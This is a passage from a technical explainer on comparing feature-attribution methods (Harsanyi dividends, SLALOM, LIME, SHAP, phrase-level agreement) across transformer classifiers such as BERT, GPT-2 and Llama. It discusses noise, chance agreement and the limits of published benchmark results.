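Short interactions were more likely than long ones to appear in both models. Noise would produce this pattern even if the models agreed equally well about short and long combinations. A Harsanyi dividend adds and subtracts one output for every subset of its words, which makes 2 outputs for a single word, 4 for a pair and 8 for three words. If each output has independent noise with variance σ², the variances add up whatever the signs, so the variance of the dividend of a set T is:

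2^|T| × σ²

Each word added to a group doubles the number of outputs used to compute its dividend, and therefore doubles the dividend's variance. If the log-odds typically vary by 0.1, a pair's dividend varies by 0.2, a four-word dividend by 0.4 and a ten-word dividend by 3.2. Even if a trained classifier always gives the same output for the same text, two training runs differ slightly on each masked text, and those differences act as noise in a comparison. They have less effect if they go in the same direction on related texts, because some of them then cancel.

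The phrase-alone and removal scores each use only two model outputs, however long the phrase is, so they are easier to compare between models than the interaction within a long phrase.

### Do additive scores suit transformers?

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that word scores suit transformers, the family that includes BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, less well than other models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

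1. If word scores add up to the output, a text reading "perfect perfect" must score further from the starting value than "perfect" alone.
2. A transformer combines words through attention, which gives each word a weight. The weights always add up to 1, so the result is an average and not a sum.
3. The average of two identical words is the same as one of them, so the output doesn't change.
4. A transformer therefore can't compute an additive score for texts of every length, unless the output is constant or depends only on the first word.

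The proof covers encoders and decoders with any number of layers but leaves out the information real models receive about each word's position. Leemann and colleagues therefore tested real models by training them on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule. The models' outputs stayed almost constant as "perfect" was repeated.

The proof depends on changing the length of the text. A transformer that gives every position equal weight could compute an additive score for texts of one fixed length, since the average is then the sum divided by a constant. The objection is therefore stronger against deleting words than against replacing them with mask tokens, which preserves the length. It applies to Shapley values when they are added to predict the output, but not when they are used to divide credit. Because the objection applies to both encoders and decoders, it can't explain a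 difference between them.

Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each word a value v and an importance s:

log-odds = Σ αᵢ × vᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

If "superb" has a value of 4, "film" has a value of 0, and "superb" has three times the weight of "film", then "superb film" scores (3/4)(4) + (1/4)(0) = 3. When up to ten random tokens were removed from a text, SLALOM predicted the model's output with up to 70% less error than the next-best method.

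However, SLALOM can represent only some interactions. Its weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest word values, so if "not" is −1 and "good" is 2, "not good" can't be −2 as in the running example. SLALOM can describe strong words that outweigh weak ones, but not a negation that makes a phrase worse than either of its words.

Leemann and colleagues also deleted the highest-scoring words from film reviews. Lower numbers in the table are better. The SLALOM column uses the version designed for fidelity, with its two scores combined into one.

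| Model | LIME | SHAP | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| DistilBERT | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| GPT-2 | 0.230 | 0.042 | 0.050 |

LIME did about ten times worse on GPT-2 than on BERT. The results aren't normalised, but SHAP's 0.042 on GPT-2 shows that a much better result was possible. So, at least in this set-up, LIME didn't explain the two models equally well. Anyone who compared the models using LIME alone could mistake a failure of the method for a difference in the phrases the models use.

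### Comparing phrases instead of tokens

Methods that agree on which phrase matters can also seem to disagree because they select different words within it. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) compared six explanation methods on one DistilBERT classifier and found that some favoured particular types of word. In two-word phrases such as "the ships", one gradient method selected the noun in 1,951 cases, and in 899 of these another selected the determiner, "the".

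Kamp and colleagues therefore divided the texts into short grammatical phrases and counted a phrase as selected if a method selected any of its tokens. Average agreement between two methods rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for phrases, on a scale where 0.5 means they never select the same item. Chance agreement was 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases, so the margin above chance grew from 0.07 to 0.12.

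But those chance levels assume four selected tokens per text, while the agreement figures come from a rule that often selected more. When Kamp and colleagues applied the same rule to shuffled scores, chance agreement averaged about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. The measured agreement is about 0.03 above chance in both cases. Phrases are still a sensible unit for comparing models with different tokenisers, but most of their higher agreement seems to come from phrases being easier to match by chance.

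### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Zheng and colleagues reported almost the same Q for "mesmerizing performances" in BERT-large and LLaMA, but without repeated training runs there is no way to tell how close two values should be. Basu and Chakraborty's win rates are easier to compare across models than raw AOPC, because each compares an explanation with random tokens on the same model. The table gives their results for e-SNLI with deletion.

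| Model | Attention scores | Gradient scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.3% | 53.9% |

Gradients were the better method for Llama 3.1 but worse than random for GPT-2, so a method that works on one decoder may fail on another. However, GPT-2's accuracy on this task was about chance, so its explanations are of predictions that were close to guesses. The table also covers only one copy of each model, and the Llama 3.1 model had no instruction tuning, unlike several of the others. The differences therefore can't be attributed to architecture.

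In *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, Firmawan and Darnoto (2026) compared four encoders: BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. SHAP scores were more faithful than attention scores for every model, on both film reviews and social media posts. They also conclude that more accurate models don't necessarily have more faithful explanations. The comparison between SHAP and attention is the safer result because it holds within each model, while the ranking of models depends on removal scores whose limits can differ between models.

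DeBERTa had the highest accuracy on both datasets, with 95.6% on the reviews and 91.3% on the posts. But only 5.8% of the posts were hate speech, so a program that always answered "not hate speech" would be right 94.2% of the time. Before comparing explanations on such data, an analyst should check that each model detects the rare class at all, since similar scores could otherwise mean only that the models all fail to detect it.
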